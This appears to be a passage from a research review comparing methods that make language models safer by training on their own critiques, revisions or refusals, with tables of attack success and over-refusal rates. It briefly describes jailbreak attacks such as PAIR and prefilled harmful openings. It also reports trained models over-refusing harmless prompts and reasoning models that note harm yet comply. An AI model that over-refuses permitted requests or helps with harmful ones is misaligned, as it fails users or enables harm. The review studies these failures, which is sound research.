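Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2025), in *RedDebate*, tested ordinary chat models, using self-critique as a comparison for their own method, in which several models debate. The table shows how often Llama Guard labelled answers to HarmBench requests unsafe. The last column compares answering once with revising by written principles:

| Model | Answering once | Revising without principles | Revising with principles | Relative reduction |
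|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 3B | 21.9% | 19.1% | 10.8% | 51% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 35.7% | 31.0% | 12.0% | 66% |
| Mistral 7B | 58.5% | 48.5% | 23.3% | 60% |
| Qwen3 8B | 41.3% | 38.8% | 8.5% | 79% |
| R1-Llama 8B | 44.8% | 43.2% | 8.3% | 81% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 47.3% | 29.1% | 8.1% | 83% |

Revising freely barely made R1-Llama safer, but revising with written principles eliminated most of its unsafe answers. Gemma and Qwen did about as well as R1-Llama, which supports the suspicion that removing refusals had weakened the critiques in the earlier experiment. However, both models are newer versions than the ones in that experiment, which could also explain the difference.

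The relative reduction tends to rise with model size, but the six models come from different families and years, so the effect of size can't be separated from that of training. The figures may also overstate how much the principles help. Asad and colleagues define the error rate as an average over all rounds of answers. If an average over three rounds had included R1-Llama's ordinary first drafts, it could not have been below about 15%. So the 8.3% figure either leaves out the first drafts or comes from a model that had the principles from the start.

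On CoSafe, however, a set of conversations in which the harm is less direct, principles raised the rate of unsafe answers for four of the six models. Only 7% to 8% of answers were unsafe when the models revised freely, but R1-Llama's rate rose from 8.0% to 13.1% with principles.

More rounds of revision did not reliably make the models safer. Llama and Phi sometimes became less safe partway through, and R1-Llama made no further corrections after its third turn. Qwen needed up to nine revisions to approach the results that the debating models achieved in three rounds.

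A model that already answers very safely has little safety left to gain. *SHARD* (2026) fine-tuned chat models on their own reworked answers and compared the harmlessness of their replies before and after. The two replies tied on 98.2% of prompts for Llama 3.1 8B and 98.3% for Llama 3.3 70B. Studies that start from models that don't refuse requests therefore show more clearly whether self-alignment can add safety, but they overstate how much it would add to a typical chat model.

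### Rewarding better revisions

In *QA-LIGN*, Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to reward a model when its revision improved on its draft. They started from a version of Llama-3.1-8B already fine-tuned to answer harmful requests. They used a frozen copy of it as the judge because, they explain, a safety-trained judge often refuses to assess harmful text.

The judge did not have to decide for itself what counts as a good answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o-mini had written 167 specific questions about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and the judge answered the relevant ones for each draft and revision. The method turned its replies into three scores between −1 and 1, and gave each answer the reward

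$$R=\min\!\left(s_{\text{harmless}},\ \frac{s_{\text{helpful}}+s_{\text{honest}}+s_{\text{harmless}}}{3}\right).$$

A harmful answer therefore could not earn a high reward by being helpful.

Before reinforcement learning, the model trained on 500 examples of a draft, a reflection and a revision. Attack success rates changed as follows, counting only the final revision:

| Test | Start | After 500 examples | After reinforcement learning |
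|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 91.2% | 80.6% | 34.5% |
| MaliciousInstruct | 85.0% | 67.3% | 13.0% |
| SORRY-Bench | 63.6% | 72.3% | 30.5% |
| HarmBench, direct requests | 80.3% | 85.3% | 60.3% |

The 500 examples taught the model the format but left it largely unsafe. On two of these tests the rate of harmful answers went up, although this may be partly because Dineen and colleagues counted an answer as harmful if it had no revision. Reinforcement learning produced nearly all of the gain without making the model refuse too much. False refusals on 200 harmless prompts fell from about 5% to 0.67%. So an 8-billion-parameter model without safety training judged well enough to make itself safer when it had specific questions to answer, though it was still unsafe on most direct HarmBench requests.

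The reward has a flaw, however. If $R_1$ is the draft's reward and $R_2$ the revision's, the total when the revision is better is

$$R_1+R_2+10\,(R_2-R_1)=11R_2-9R_1.$$

The model therefore gets a higher reward when its draft is worse. If a good revision scores 0.8, the total is 17.8 with a terrible draft that scores −1, but only 1.6 with a draft as good as the revision. Dineen and colleagues saw harmful drafts persist after 100 training steps and expected longer training to improve them, but this formula rewards worse drafts. Anyone who used the method would have to hide the drafts from users or change the bonus.

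### Starting from a pretrained model

Most of these models could already hold a conversation before they began to revise. *Tinker*, a call for community projects from the AI company Thinking Machines, invited researchers to replicate Constitutional AI starting from a model that had only been pretrained, because developers usually start from one already tuned to follow instructions.

*Constitutional AI from Base Models* tested self-revision on the pretrained Llama-3.2-3B. The author fine-tuned the model on six helpful answers written by hand, had it revise each of its own drafts four times, and used DPO to train it to prefer the revisions. Over ten runs, the attack success rate on 24 jailbreak prompts fell from 88.75% to 87.92%, or by two answers out of 240. An earlier set of runs, done before the author fixed several bugs, had shown an average improvement of 50%, ranging from 4% to 71%. DPO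 had only 42 pairs to train on, so the experiment can't show whether the model or the dataset was too small. Citing the collapse of Llama 3-8B, the author suggested that 3 billion parameters might be near the minimum, but the experiment didn't test this.

A pretrained model with 7 billion parameters can learn from good revisions written by a much larger model. In *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk*, Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026) started from the pretrained Mistral 7B. A version trained only to be helpful gave unsafe answers to 96% of HarmBench requests, and further training on constitutional revisions made it safer. A constitution based on deference to human authority left it less safe on HarmBench than one based on general harmlessness or on virtue ethics. A model with 405 billion parameters wrote the critiques and revisions for Mistral 7B because the researchers wanted high-quality training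 data. Only their models with 35 and 123 billion parameters wrote their own.

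## Do larger models gain more from safety data they write themselves?

Applying one method to several sizes of the same model family tests the effect of size better than comparing models from different families. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) did this in *THINKSAFE* with seven models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and two larger ones. The method removed a bigger share of harmful answers in larger models, although this advantage levelled off at about 4 billion parameters. Later experiments suggest that part of the advantage came from how the researchers trained the small models.

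### Refusal steering, step by step

ThinkSafe targets reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer. Training a model to reason can weaken its earlier safety training, and restoring safety often makes the model's reasoning worse, a loss researchers call the safety tax.

Lee and colleagues took their prompts from SafeChain, a collection of harmful and harmless requests. They inserted an instruction before each harmful request: "The following prompt is harmful. You should refuse to answer the prompt." They added nothing to the harmless requests. The starting model then wrote its reasoning and an answer for each request. Llama-Guard-3-8B, a guard model, checked all the answers, and the researchers removed those it labelled unsafe. They then fine-tuned the model on the remaining answers, paired with the original requests without the instruction.

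The fine-tuning used LoRA, which keeps a model's original parameters fixed and trains a small number of added ones. Earlier work had found that this protects a model's other skills.

The developer uses prompt labels from outside the model to choose which requests to steer, and the separate guard model checks the answers. Like the experiment in which GPT-4o judged Llama 3-8B's answers, this one therefore doesn't test whether the model can recognise harm.

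Direct instructions worked best. On Qwen3-0.6B, putting the instruction after the request made little difference, but asking the model to evaluate the risks or examine the harmful intent before refusing left it less safe. In the bias experiments with Phi-3 and Llama-2, smaller models also did best when the prompt spelled out the answer.

### The smallest change that removes the rejected answers

Lee and colleagues give a mathematical reason for using a model's own answers. For a given request, let $p(y)$ be the probability that the starting model gives answer $y$, and let $\alpha$ be the total probability of all the answers that pass the guard. Discarding the others and rescaling gives $p^+(y)=p(y)/\alpha$. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far another set of probabilities $r$ is from the original:

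$$\mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,p)=\sum_y r(y)\log\frac{r(y)}{p(y)}$$

If $r$ contains only accepted answers, one can replace $p(y)$ with $\alpha\,p^+(y)$, which gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,p)=-\log\alpha+\mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,p^+).$$

The first term is the same for every $r$. The second is zero when $r$ equals $p^+$ and positive otherwise. So a model that must give only accepted answers changes least if it keeps its own accepted answers in their original proportions.

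Suppose a model answers a harmful request with a reasoned refusal 30% of the time, a curt refusal 10% of the time and a harmful answer 60% of the time. Filtering out the harmful answers leaves 75% reasoned and 25% curt refusals, and this set has a divergence of 0.92 from the model's original answers. A teacher that prefers curt refusals might write 25% reasoned and 75% curt ones. That set is equally safe, but its divergence is 1.47.

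Refusal steering complicates this, because the instruction can also change the proportions of the accepted answers. Let $\lambda$ be the share of harmful prompts, and let $H$ be the average extra divergence that steering causes on them. Let $G_b$ and $G_h$ be a teacher's average extra divergence on harmless and harmful prompts. ThinkSafe's training answers are then closer to the original model than the teacher's by

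$$(1-\lambda)\,G_b+\lambda\,G_h-\lambda H.$$

This is positive unless steering distorts the refusals by more than the teacher's total mismatch. The researchers didn't measure these quantities directly, but they measured how predictable each training set was to the starting model. Qwen3-1.7B's perplexity (roughly, the number of equally likely tokens it is choosing between) was 1.55 on its own answers and 7.35 on STAR-1, a set of 1,000 examples written with a larger model. The lower perplexity on its own answers supports the theory but doesn't prove it, because text with little variety also has low perplexity.

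The theory gives no reason to expect larger models to gain more, since its formulas don't include the number of parameters. Size could matter indirectly through $\alpha$. A model that rarely gives an acceptable answer has a larger $-\log\alpha$, so it has to change more.

### Results from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters

Lee and colleagues summarise safety as the average of four percentages, where lower is better. Three are the shares of harmful answers on HarmBench, StrongReject and WildJailbreak, which are all sets of harmful requests. The fourth is the share of XSTest's safe prompts that the model refuses. The R1-Distill models in the table learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1:

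| Starting model | Before | After | Fall (points) | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 48.2 | 29.7 | 19 | 39% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 35.3 | 17.4 | 18 | 51% |
| Qwen3-4B | 22.6 | 5.1 | 18 | 78% |
| Qwen3-8B | 19.6 | 4.5 | 15 | 77% |
| Qwen3-14B | 17.4 | 3.0 | 14 | 83% |
| Qwen3-32B | 19.7 | 5.6 | 14 | 72% |
| R1-Distill 1.5B | 50.2 | 42.2 | 8 | 16% |
| R1-Distill 7B | 43.7 | 29.5 | 14 | 33% |
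| R1-Distill 8B | 39.1 | 19.1 | 20 | 51% |

The smallest Qwen3 model gained slightly more than the largest in percentage points. However, the relative gain doubled between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters and then stayed roughly the same. The two measures differ because the larger models had less room to improve. On StrongReject, for example, Qwen3-0.6B started at 66% and fell to 34%, whereas Qwen3-8B started at only 4.5%.

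The change in the odds of a harmful answer (the ratio of harmful to safe answers) depends less on the starting level. When the odds are calculated from the average rate across the three sets of harmful requests, ThinkSafe reduced them by a factor of 2.8 at 0.6 billion parameters, 3.0 at 1.7 billion, 6.9 at 4 billion and 5.9 at 8 billion. Dividing by a smaller number therefore doesn't fully explain the larger models' advantage.

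The R1-Distill models show a steeper trend, but the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models began as Qwen models and the 8-billion-parameter one began as a Llama model. The rise from 33% to 51% between the last two is probably due more to the different starting model than to the extra billion parameters. Training history also matters among the smaller models, where Qwen3-1.7B improved by 51% and the R1-Distill model of nearly the same size by only 16%. With IterAlign, a different method that the next section describes, smaller models often gained more than larger ones.

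ThinkSafe did little harm to the models' reasoning. The average score on four mathematics and science tests fell by one point for Qwen3-0.6B and half a point for Qwen3-1.7B, but rose by two to three points for the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models.

One weakness of the scoring is that the average mixes harm with over-refusal, so a model can improve its score by refusing almost everything. When Lee and colleagues tested another method, training Qwen3-0.6B on short fixed refusals, its average improved from 48.2 to 43.9, but it refused 83.6% of XSTest's safe prompts. This problem matters less for ThinkSafe, whose models refused at most 6.4% of those prompts. Counting only harmful answers gives relative falls of 40%, 52%, 81% and 78% for the four smaller Qwen3 models, almost the same as in the table.

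The other weakness is that Llama Guard both filtered the training data and graded the harmful answers, so the models may have learned to pass its checks in particular. Filtering with a different guard model, WildGuard, changed no average by more than one point, so the choice of filter seems unimportant. But Llama Guard still did the grading, and Lenin and colleagues found it worse at recognising harmful answers than several newer guards.

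### Why the smallest models gained less

The smallest models wrote enough safe answers, so a shortage can't explain why they gained less. With the refusal instruction in place, the guard rejected only 4.8% of Qwen3-0.6B's answers to harmful requests, 3.3% at 1.7 billion parameters, 0.35% at 4 billion and 0.16% at 8 billion. The R1-Distill 1.5B model had the highest rejection rate of the seven, at 12.9%. The smallest models could evidently write refusals when instructed to, but they carried less of that behaviour over to requests without the instruction.

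The quality of the models' reasoning may partly explain this. When the researchers removed the reasoning from the refusals before training, the safety average got much worse for R1-Distill 7B (from 29.5 to 44.4) and R1-Distill 8B (from 19.1 to 33.7). It improved slightly for Qwen3-0.6B (from 29.6 to 27.0), although that model lost two points on the reasoning tests. The smallest model's reasoning about safety apparently added nothing to its refusals.

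The training method probably matters more than model size. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) repeated ThinkSafe on five models but trained all their parameters. It also tested an on-policy version, in which the model learns from answers it writes during training rather than from a fixed set written beforehand.

In the on-policy version, the model answers a harmful request without any instruction. A frozen copy of the starting model then processes the same answer with a refusal instruction $c$ in its prompt, and training pulls the model's probabilities for each next token towards the copy's. For a request $x$ and an answer $y$, the loss is

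$$\sum_t D\big(p_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid c,x,y_{<t}),\;p_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big),$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the answer before token $t$ and $D$ is the average of the KL divergences in the two directions. For harmless requests, the copy gets an instruction to help. The model and the copy disagreed most within the first ten tokens of an answer to a harmful request, especially on openings such as "Sure" and "Here". This loss concentrates on those tokens, whereas ordinary fine-tuning weights every token equally.

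The table gives the average share of harmful answers on the same three tests, with relative changes in brackets:

| Starting model | Before | ThinkSafe, all parameters | On-policy version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 65.9% | 19.0% (−71%) | 15.4% (−77%) |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 49.2% | 13.8% (−72%) | 3.9% (−92%) |
| Qwen3-8B | 27.3% | 1.1% (−96%) | 1.9% (−93%) |
| R1-Distill 1.5B | 73.3% | 42.0% (−43%) | 32.3% (−56%) |
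| R1-Distill 8B | 54.8% | 10.0% (−82%) | 8.8% (−84%) |

Larger models still gained more in relative terms, but the small ones did far better than in the original study. Training all of Qwen3-0.6B's parameters with ThinkSafe removed 71% of its harmful answers, compared with 40% using LoRA in the original study. The studies also differed in batch size and in how the models generated test answers, so training all the parameters may not explain the whole difference. With the on-policy version, Qwen3-1.7B did about as well as Qwen3-8B.

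Some of this safety came from refusing harmless requests. After ThinkSafe training, Qwen3-0.6B refused 5.1% of XSTest's safe prompts but 24.4% of WildBenign, a set of harmless prompts from the WildJailbreak collection, up from 0.2% before training. For Qwen3-8B, the WildBenign rate rose from 0.5% to 14.9%. The on-policy version reduced these refusals for four of the five models but increased them for Qwen3-1.7B, which refused 20.8%. That model's 92% improvement therefore overstates how much it learned about harm.

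Larger models also gained more against PAIR, an attack in which another model keeps rewriting the harmful request in response to the target's answers. ThinkSafe reduced PAIR's success rate by 48% for Qwen3-0.6B, 47% for Qwen3-1.7B and 71% for Qwen3-8B. The on-policy version did worse than ThinkSafe against PAIR for three of the five models. It did better than ThinkSafe for all five when the attacker wrote the opening words of the harmful answer, the part its training had concentrated on.

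### How much the instruction matters

Fu and colleagues also compared 30 refusal instructions by how often each one turned a frozen model's unsafe answer into a safe one. For Qwen3-0.6B, an instruction never to comply with harmful prompts did this for 11% of HarmBench requests, while a stricter instruction that also ruled out partial answers and academic discussion did so for 77.5%.

Fu and colleagues then trained models with three of the instructions, using only 96 harmful prompts. Qwen3-0.6B's attack success rate on HarmBench was 73% with the weakest instruction and 5% with the strictest. The three instructions ranked in the same order for Qwen3-1.7B and R1-Distill 1.5B. In their results, Qwen3-0.6B's refusals of WildBenign prompts rose from 0.3% to 23.5%, although they conclude that stronger instructions made the models safer without a corresponding rise in over-refusal. They also chose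 the best instruction partly by its HarmBench results, so the on-policy models' HarmBench scores are probably slightly too good.

A small gain in a small model may thus reflect a weak instruction. ThinkSafe's original wording was mild compared with the strictest one here.

### Self-written and teacher-written answers

Without steering, Lee and colleagues' method did not make Qwen3-8B safer. They had the model write five answers to each request and kept the request only if all five passed the guard. After training, the model's safety average was 21.3, slightly worse than the 19.6 it started with (lower is safer).

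This was a harsh comparison, because the filter removed the requests the model most needed to learn from. If a model answers a request safely with probability $\alpha$, the filter keeps the request with probability $\alpha^5$, which is 59% when $\alpha$ is 0.9 but only 3% when $\alpha$ is 0.5. Keeping any request with at least one safe answer would have retained 97% of requests with an $\alpha$ of 0.5. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well a more lenient filter would work without steering.

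Replacing the model's own answers with a teacher's had mixed results. Training on SafeChain, whose answers come from a much larger reasoning model, lowered Qwen3-0.6B's safety average from 48.2 to 45.3 but raised Qwen3-8B's from 19.6 to 29.4 (lower is safer). Fu and colleagues also found that Qwen3-8B gave more harmful answers after training on SafeChain's answers. A larger teacher doesn't guarantee safer training data, and these answers did the most damage to the models that were safest before training.

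Steering the teacher model as well makes the comparison fairer. When R1-Distill 1.5B trained on refusals from Qwen3-1.7B, its average score on the safety tests, where lower is safer, fell by 14.3 points, compared with 8 points when it trained on its own refusals. But its reasoning got worse, and Qwen3-1.7B lost 22.6 points on the reasoning tests when it trained on R1-Distill's answers. Training a weak model on its own answers may preserve its skills best but make it less safe than training it on another model's answers.

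Lee and colleagues also tried larger teachers from the same model family. Training R1-Distill 1.5B on its own answers gave a larger ratio of reasoning gain to safety gain than training it on the 8-billion-parameter model's answers. Qwen3-0.6B lost some reasoning ability whether it was trained on its own answers or on those of larger Qwen3 models. A developer can't tell from such a ratio which teacher made the model safest.

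The clearest comparison of the trade-off comes from Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EOPSA*, who trained three models with several methods. Each cell of the table gives the average share of harmful answers on four tests, followed by the average share of refusals on two sets of harmless prompts:

| Training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | R1-Distill 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.6% / 0.2% | 28.6% / 1.2% | 54.8% / 1.4% |
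| ThinkSafe | 20.5% / 2.6% | 7.0% / 2.8% | 29.6% / 4.2% |
| STAR-1 (larger teacher) | 11.7% / 22.8% | 7.3% / 13.2% | 8.0% / 29.2% |
| Reinforcement learning | 16.3% / 13.4% | 4.9% / 7.4% | 14.6% / 8.2% |
| Fu and colleagues' on-policy version | 11.3% / 10.6% | 3.3% / 6.4% | 6.6% / 12.6% |
| EOPSA | 8.9% / 6.2% | 1.9% / 6.2% | 3.9% / 14.6% |

At 4 billion parameters, training on self-written answers prevented harm as well as training on STAR-1 did, and caused much less over-refusal. At 1.7 billion, the model trained on its own answers gave nearly twice as many harmful answers as the model trained on STAR-1, but refused far fewer harmless requests. The larger R1-Distill 7B showed the same trade-off more strongly, so size alone doesn't explain the difference.

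EOPSA, the last method in the table, is a refinement of on-policy training. Its premise is that the frozen copy becomes less able to turn an answer back towards refusal once the model has written a long harmful opening, so it begins with short answers and lengthens them when the copy can turn at least 75% of them back. It also trains only on tokens where the copy turns towards refusal or mentions a risk, about seven per example for Qwen3-1.7B. An outside language model wrote the word lists that identify these tokens, so the model does not select them entirely by itself. EOPSA made the 1.7-billion-parameter model safer than ThinkSafe did and reduced its reasoning ability less, by about 1 point on average compared with 2.5. This again suggests that the original experiment did not reach the limit of what small models can learn from their own output.

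A developer can also adapt a teacher's answers to the model being trained. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* tested this on s1.1-7B, a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters.

In the 2026 paper, a model trained on STAR-1 examples refined to resemble its own writing gave harmful answers 4.8% of the time on one test, compared with 17.1% when trained on the unrefined examples. It also kept more of its reasoning ability with the refined examples.

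### Comparison with online reinforcement learning

Writing all the answers in advance saves a great deal of computation. Lee and colleagues compared ThinkSafe on Qwen3-0.6B with a standard form of reinforcement learning, in which the model wrote eight answers to each request and the guard's confidence that an answer was safe served as the reward. They also tried on-policy self-distillation, similar to the method that Fu and colleagues used. The ThinkSafe times include writing the data:

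| Method | Safety average | Reasoning average | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| ThinkSafe | 29.7 | 44.0 | 3.05 |
| ThinkSafe with a penalty for drift on harmless requests | 26.4 | 45.5 | 3.45 |
| Reinforcement learning | 37.0 | 45.7 | 21.3 |
| On-policy self-distillation | 28.9 | 45.7 | 37.2 |

ThinkSafe may not outperform reinforcement learning in every setting. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, all three models gave fewer harmful answers after reinforcement learning than after ThinkSafe, but they also over-refused more. Neither study shows that a small model needs online training to become safer. The penalty for drift, which takes little compute, recovered most of the difference in reasoning.

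### Teaching a narrower boundary

ThinkSafe relies on the model already knowing roughly what to refuse, an assumption the next section examines. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) applied the same approach to a rule that Qwen3-8B did not already follow. They wanted it to refuse requests for political persuasion and manipulation but still answer factual questions about politics. Before training, it refused only 9.5% of the persuasion requests.

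Steering was much less reliable here. After one attempt per prompt, 8,009 (19.9%) still had no accepted refusal, whereas Llama Guard had rejected only 0.16% of the same model's steered answers in the ThinkSafe experiment. But López-Ávila and colleagues required a refusal, while Llama Guard required only a safe answer. Discarding the failed prompts could remove the hardest examples, so the researchers retried them with stronger instructions, which left only 79 without a refusal.

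Training on the completed set raised refusals of persuasion requests to 84.8%. It also lowered the average share of harmful answers on HarmBench, StrongReject and WildJailbreak from 26.3% to 0.14%, although none of the training prompts came from those tests. By attack success, this is one of the most successful cases of self-alignment at 8 billion parameters, but the model also refused 74% of XSTest's safe prompts, up from 2%.

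Adding harmless examples corrected much of the problem, and refusals of safe prompts were less common when the model wrote the answers itself. In a separate comparison, the researchers added about 5,000 harmless requests with answers from an outside model, and Qwen3-8B refused 15.2% of XSTest's safe prompts. With its own answers to almost the same requests, it refused 5.2%, but there was a modest rise in harmful answers. The researchers had checked that the model's own answers were not refusals but had not checked the outside model's answers, which may explain some of the improvement.

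They also wrote pairs of requests on the same subject, one harmless and one harmful. In one pair, the harmless request asks what role the Australian Border Force played in a refugee policy, and the harmful one asks for an argument that its enforcement of the policy was malicious. Adding the harmless requests to the training data cut refusals of new harmless requests of this kind from 32.9% to 4.2%. Refusals of the matching harmful requests fell only from 91.9% to 87.7%.

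R1-Distill 7B also benefited, but its refusals were less precise. With another mixture of training data, adding harmless halves reduced refusals of harmless requests from 53.0% to 4.6% for Qwen3-8B and from 82.0% to 28.7% for R1-Distill 7B. The two models are nearly the same size, so their training histories probably explain most of this difference. Size may still help within a family. *Think Before Refusal* (2025) trained Llama-2 and Gemma-2 models to reflect on safety before refusing, and false refusals fell more in the larger models of each family.

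## How much does earlier instruction and safety training matter?

*IterAlign* (Chen, Wen and colleagues, 2024) applied one method to three relatives of Llama-2, each at 7 and 13 billion parameters. Comparing models of the same size but with different earlier training helps separate the effect of training history from that of size. The safety-trained models gained almost nothing on a multiple-choice test of harmlessness, but the safety-trained model gained the most when people rated the truthfulness of the models' written answers.

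### One method and three training histories

Llama-2 had only been pretrained. Vicuna-1.5 had been trained for conversation using about 70,000 chats that users had shared online, but had no training on human preferences. Llama-2-chat had both instruction and safety training, using over a million human annotations.

IterAlign gives a model prompts designed to provoke bad answers. GPT-3.5 picks out the bad ones, and GPT-4 writes principles that address their common faults. The model then revises each bad answer using these principles, one after another, and trains on the final revision. The cycle repeats with new prompts. The first principles GPT-4 wrote for Vicuna 7B were general, such as not supporting harmful acts, while one of the last was to double-check mathematical calculations.

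The model only has to write better answers and learn from them, because GPT models judge the answers. After revision, GPT-3.5 rated no answers as bad. That would be a remarkable result for a purely pretrained model, so GPT-3.5 may have judged the answers too leniently.

Chen and colleagues measured harmlessness by having each model choose the better of two replies. Their published scores are all multiples of 1/58, or about 0.017, which fits a test of 58 questions. The table therefore gives the number of right answers as well as the score. The training prompts came from Anthropic's dataset:

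| Starting model | 7B, right answers | 7B, score | 13B, right answers | 13B, score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 (pretrained) | 36 → 45 | 0.62 → 0.78 | 39 → 43 | 0.67 → 0.74 |
| Vicuna-1.5 (instruction training) | 46 → 54 | 0.79 → 0.93 | 46 → 47 | 0.79 → 0.81 |
| Llama-2-chat (safety training) | 52 → 53 | 0.90 → 0.91 | 53 → 53 | 0.91 → 0.91 |

The chat model gained only one correct answer, and Llama-2 13B gained four. Both gains could be luck. Even if none of Llama-2 13B's answers changed from right to wrong, four changes in the same direction would happen by chance one time in eight. Chen and colleagues trained each model only once, so they could not measure how much the results vary between runs.

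The smaller models' apparent advantage also depends on the training prompts. When the prompts came from HarmfulQA, a set of 1,960 harmful questions, the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model gained two right answers and the 13-billion-parameter model gained seven.

Chen and colleagues also claim that Llama-2 7B scored higher overall after IterAlign (0.8140) than Llama-2-chat, which Meta trained with human feedback (0.7828). The 0.8140 can't be right, because the model scored 0.655, 0.695, 0.639 and 0.814 on the four parts of the test, so its overall score must be below 0.814. The parts add up to 153 right answers out of 221, or 0.692. With Anthropic's prompts the model reached 0.738, still below Llama-2-chat. Vicuna 7B did reach 0.8145, which is consistent with its scores on the four parts, but it started from 0.751.

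In the human ratings, by contrast, the models with earlier instruction training gained more. Annotators read the 13-billion-parameter models' answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite false answers. The share they found satisfactory rose from 28% to 56% for Llama-2-chat and from 29% to 44% for Vicuna, but only from 7.5% to 10% for the pretrained Llama-2. These figures are consistent with 120 ratings per model, which would make the pretrained model's gain three ratings and the chat model's 33. On the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, none of the three models gained more than three points.

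The ratings measure truthfulness, not harmlessness, so they don't show that Llama-2-chat became safer. They do show that a safety-trained model can learn a lot from its own revisions when it has room to improve. They also suggest that a pretrained model can get better at choosing between two replies without getting much better at writing one.

### Less harm left to remove

Newer chat models show the same ceiling. Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Instincts*, trained chat models using only their own confidence as the reward. They measured confidence by entropy, averaged over the $T$ tokens of an answer:

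$$\bar H=-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{v}p_t(v)\log p_t(v),$$

where $p_t(v)$ is the probability that the model gives to token $v$ at position $t$. If the model is split evenly between two tokens, the entropy at that position is 0.69. If it gives one of them 90%, the entropy is 0.33. Under jailbreak attacks, Llama-3.1-8B's safe answers averaged 0.48 and its harmful ones 1.16, roughly the difference between choosing from 1.6 and from 3.2 equally likely tokens. The other three chat models they tested were also more confident when they refused.

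The reward for an answer was $-\bar H$. For each of 15,000 unlabelled prompts, the model wrote several answers, and reinforcement learning favoured those with above-average confidence. The table gives the average success rate of 20 kinds of jailbreak. Its last column shows what happened when Shen and colleagues instead fine-tuned the models on answers annotated by people:

| Starting model | Before | Trained on its own confidence | Fine-tuned on human-annotated answers |
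|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.7% | 0.9% | 11.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 15.3% | 1.3% | 12.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4.4% | 0% | 13.9% |

Self-alignment eliminated every successful attack on Llama-3.2-3B, but the gain in percentage points was the smallest of the three models because Llama started with the lowest attack success rate. It was also the only model that became less safe when fine-tuned on outside answers.

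This method needs a model with earlier safety training. Shen and colleagues think refusals are confident because the model has been trained to refuse so often. A model without that training might be just as confident when it complies with harmful requests, and the same reward would then make it more harmful.

### Does the model already know what to refuse?

Many researchers think that a model has already learned what is harmful before safety training, and that the training mostly gets it to act on what it has learned. If so, a small model could become much safer after training on a few examples of its own writing.

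The view has two versions, which lead to different expectations for pretrained models. *AlphaAlign* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) attributes the knowledge to pretraining, because so much ordinary text discusses harm. Its method instructs the model to assess each request in writing before answering. The model earns reward for refusing requests labelled harmful and loses reward for refusing those labelled harmless. The training includes no examples of good safety reasoning, yet fewer than 200 steps made a substantial difference. But the labels show the model which requests to refuse, so some of that difference could come from new learning.

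Lee and colleagues make a narrower assumption for ThinkSafe, that the model keeps knowledge from earlier safety training. They warn that this may not hold for pretrained models that have had none. Their large improvements in Qwen3 models are therefore weak evidence of the results a developer should expect with a model that has had no safety training.

The main evidence for activation is how little data some models need. *R1-ACT* (2025) describes training an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model on 1,000 examples in 90 minutes on a single graphics card. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* goes further and compares about 1,000 examples with only 10, taken from three datasets written with other models. The starting model was s1.1-7B. All figures are percentages:

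| Training data | Examples | Safe answers, StrongReject | Harmful answers, BeaverTails | Over-refusal, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 38.0 | 55.1 | 0 |
| DirectRefusal | 1,000 | 99.7 | 1.2 | 50.2 |
| DirectRefusal | 10 | 87.9 | 5.7 | 48.2 |
| STAR-1 | 1,000 | 99.7 | 17.1 | 50.8 |
| STAR-1 | 10 | 98.1 | 3.1 | 69.8 |
| R1-ACT | 959 | 98.1 | 40.0 | 18.8 |
| R1-ACT | 10 | 75.4 | 28.8 | 56.2 |

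When s1.1-7B was trained on only 10 examples from STAR-1 or R1-ACT, it gave fewer harmful answers on BeaverTails than when it was trained on the full set, but it also refused many more harmless requests. It seems to have learned to refuse in general more than to recognize harmful requests. The 10 R1-ACT examples were all harmful requests. The full R1-ACT set also contains harmless ones and trains the model to state whether a request is harmful before deciding whether to answer, which probably explains why training on it led to far fewer refusals of harmless requests.

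The starting model, s1.1-7B, is also a poor test of whether the knowledge comes from pretraining, because its developers made it by training an existing chat model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to reason. The chat model gave safe answers 82.8% of the time on the paper's three main safety tests, compared with 38.3% for s1.1-7B. A few examples may only have restored safe behavior that the reasoning training had weakened.

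### Refusals lost through reasoning training

*Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2026) examined models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters after further training on mathematics, science or code, with no harmful content. Refusals of harmful requests fell sharply across model families and training methods, and larger size did not protect a model. In many cases, a model's written reasoning included a statement that the request was harmful, but the model still helped.

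When Yong and Bach asked three of the reasoning models to classify harmful requests, the models labelled 95% to 99% of them unsafe. This supports the idea that the ability to recognise harm survives reasoning training, but every request in the test was harmful, so a model that always answered "unsafe" would have scored 100%. Stronger evidence comes from a second experiment, in which Yong and Bach strengthened the internal signal associated with harmfulness while s1.1-7B was reasoning, and its answers became safer. They also found that adding as few as 50 safety examples to the reasoning training gave a 7-billion-parameter model refusal rates above 95%.

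A simpler test avoids retraining altogether. Qwen3 models can answer with or without written reasoning, so a researcher can change the behaviour and leave the parameters alone. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, did this at four sizes. The figures are the share of final answers that a judge model labelled unsafe:

| Model | Without written reasoning | With written reasoning |
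|---|---|---|
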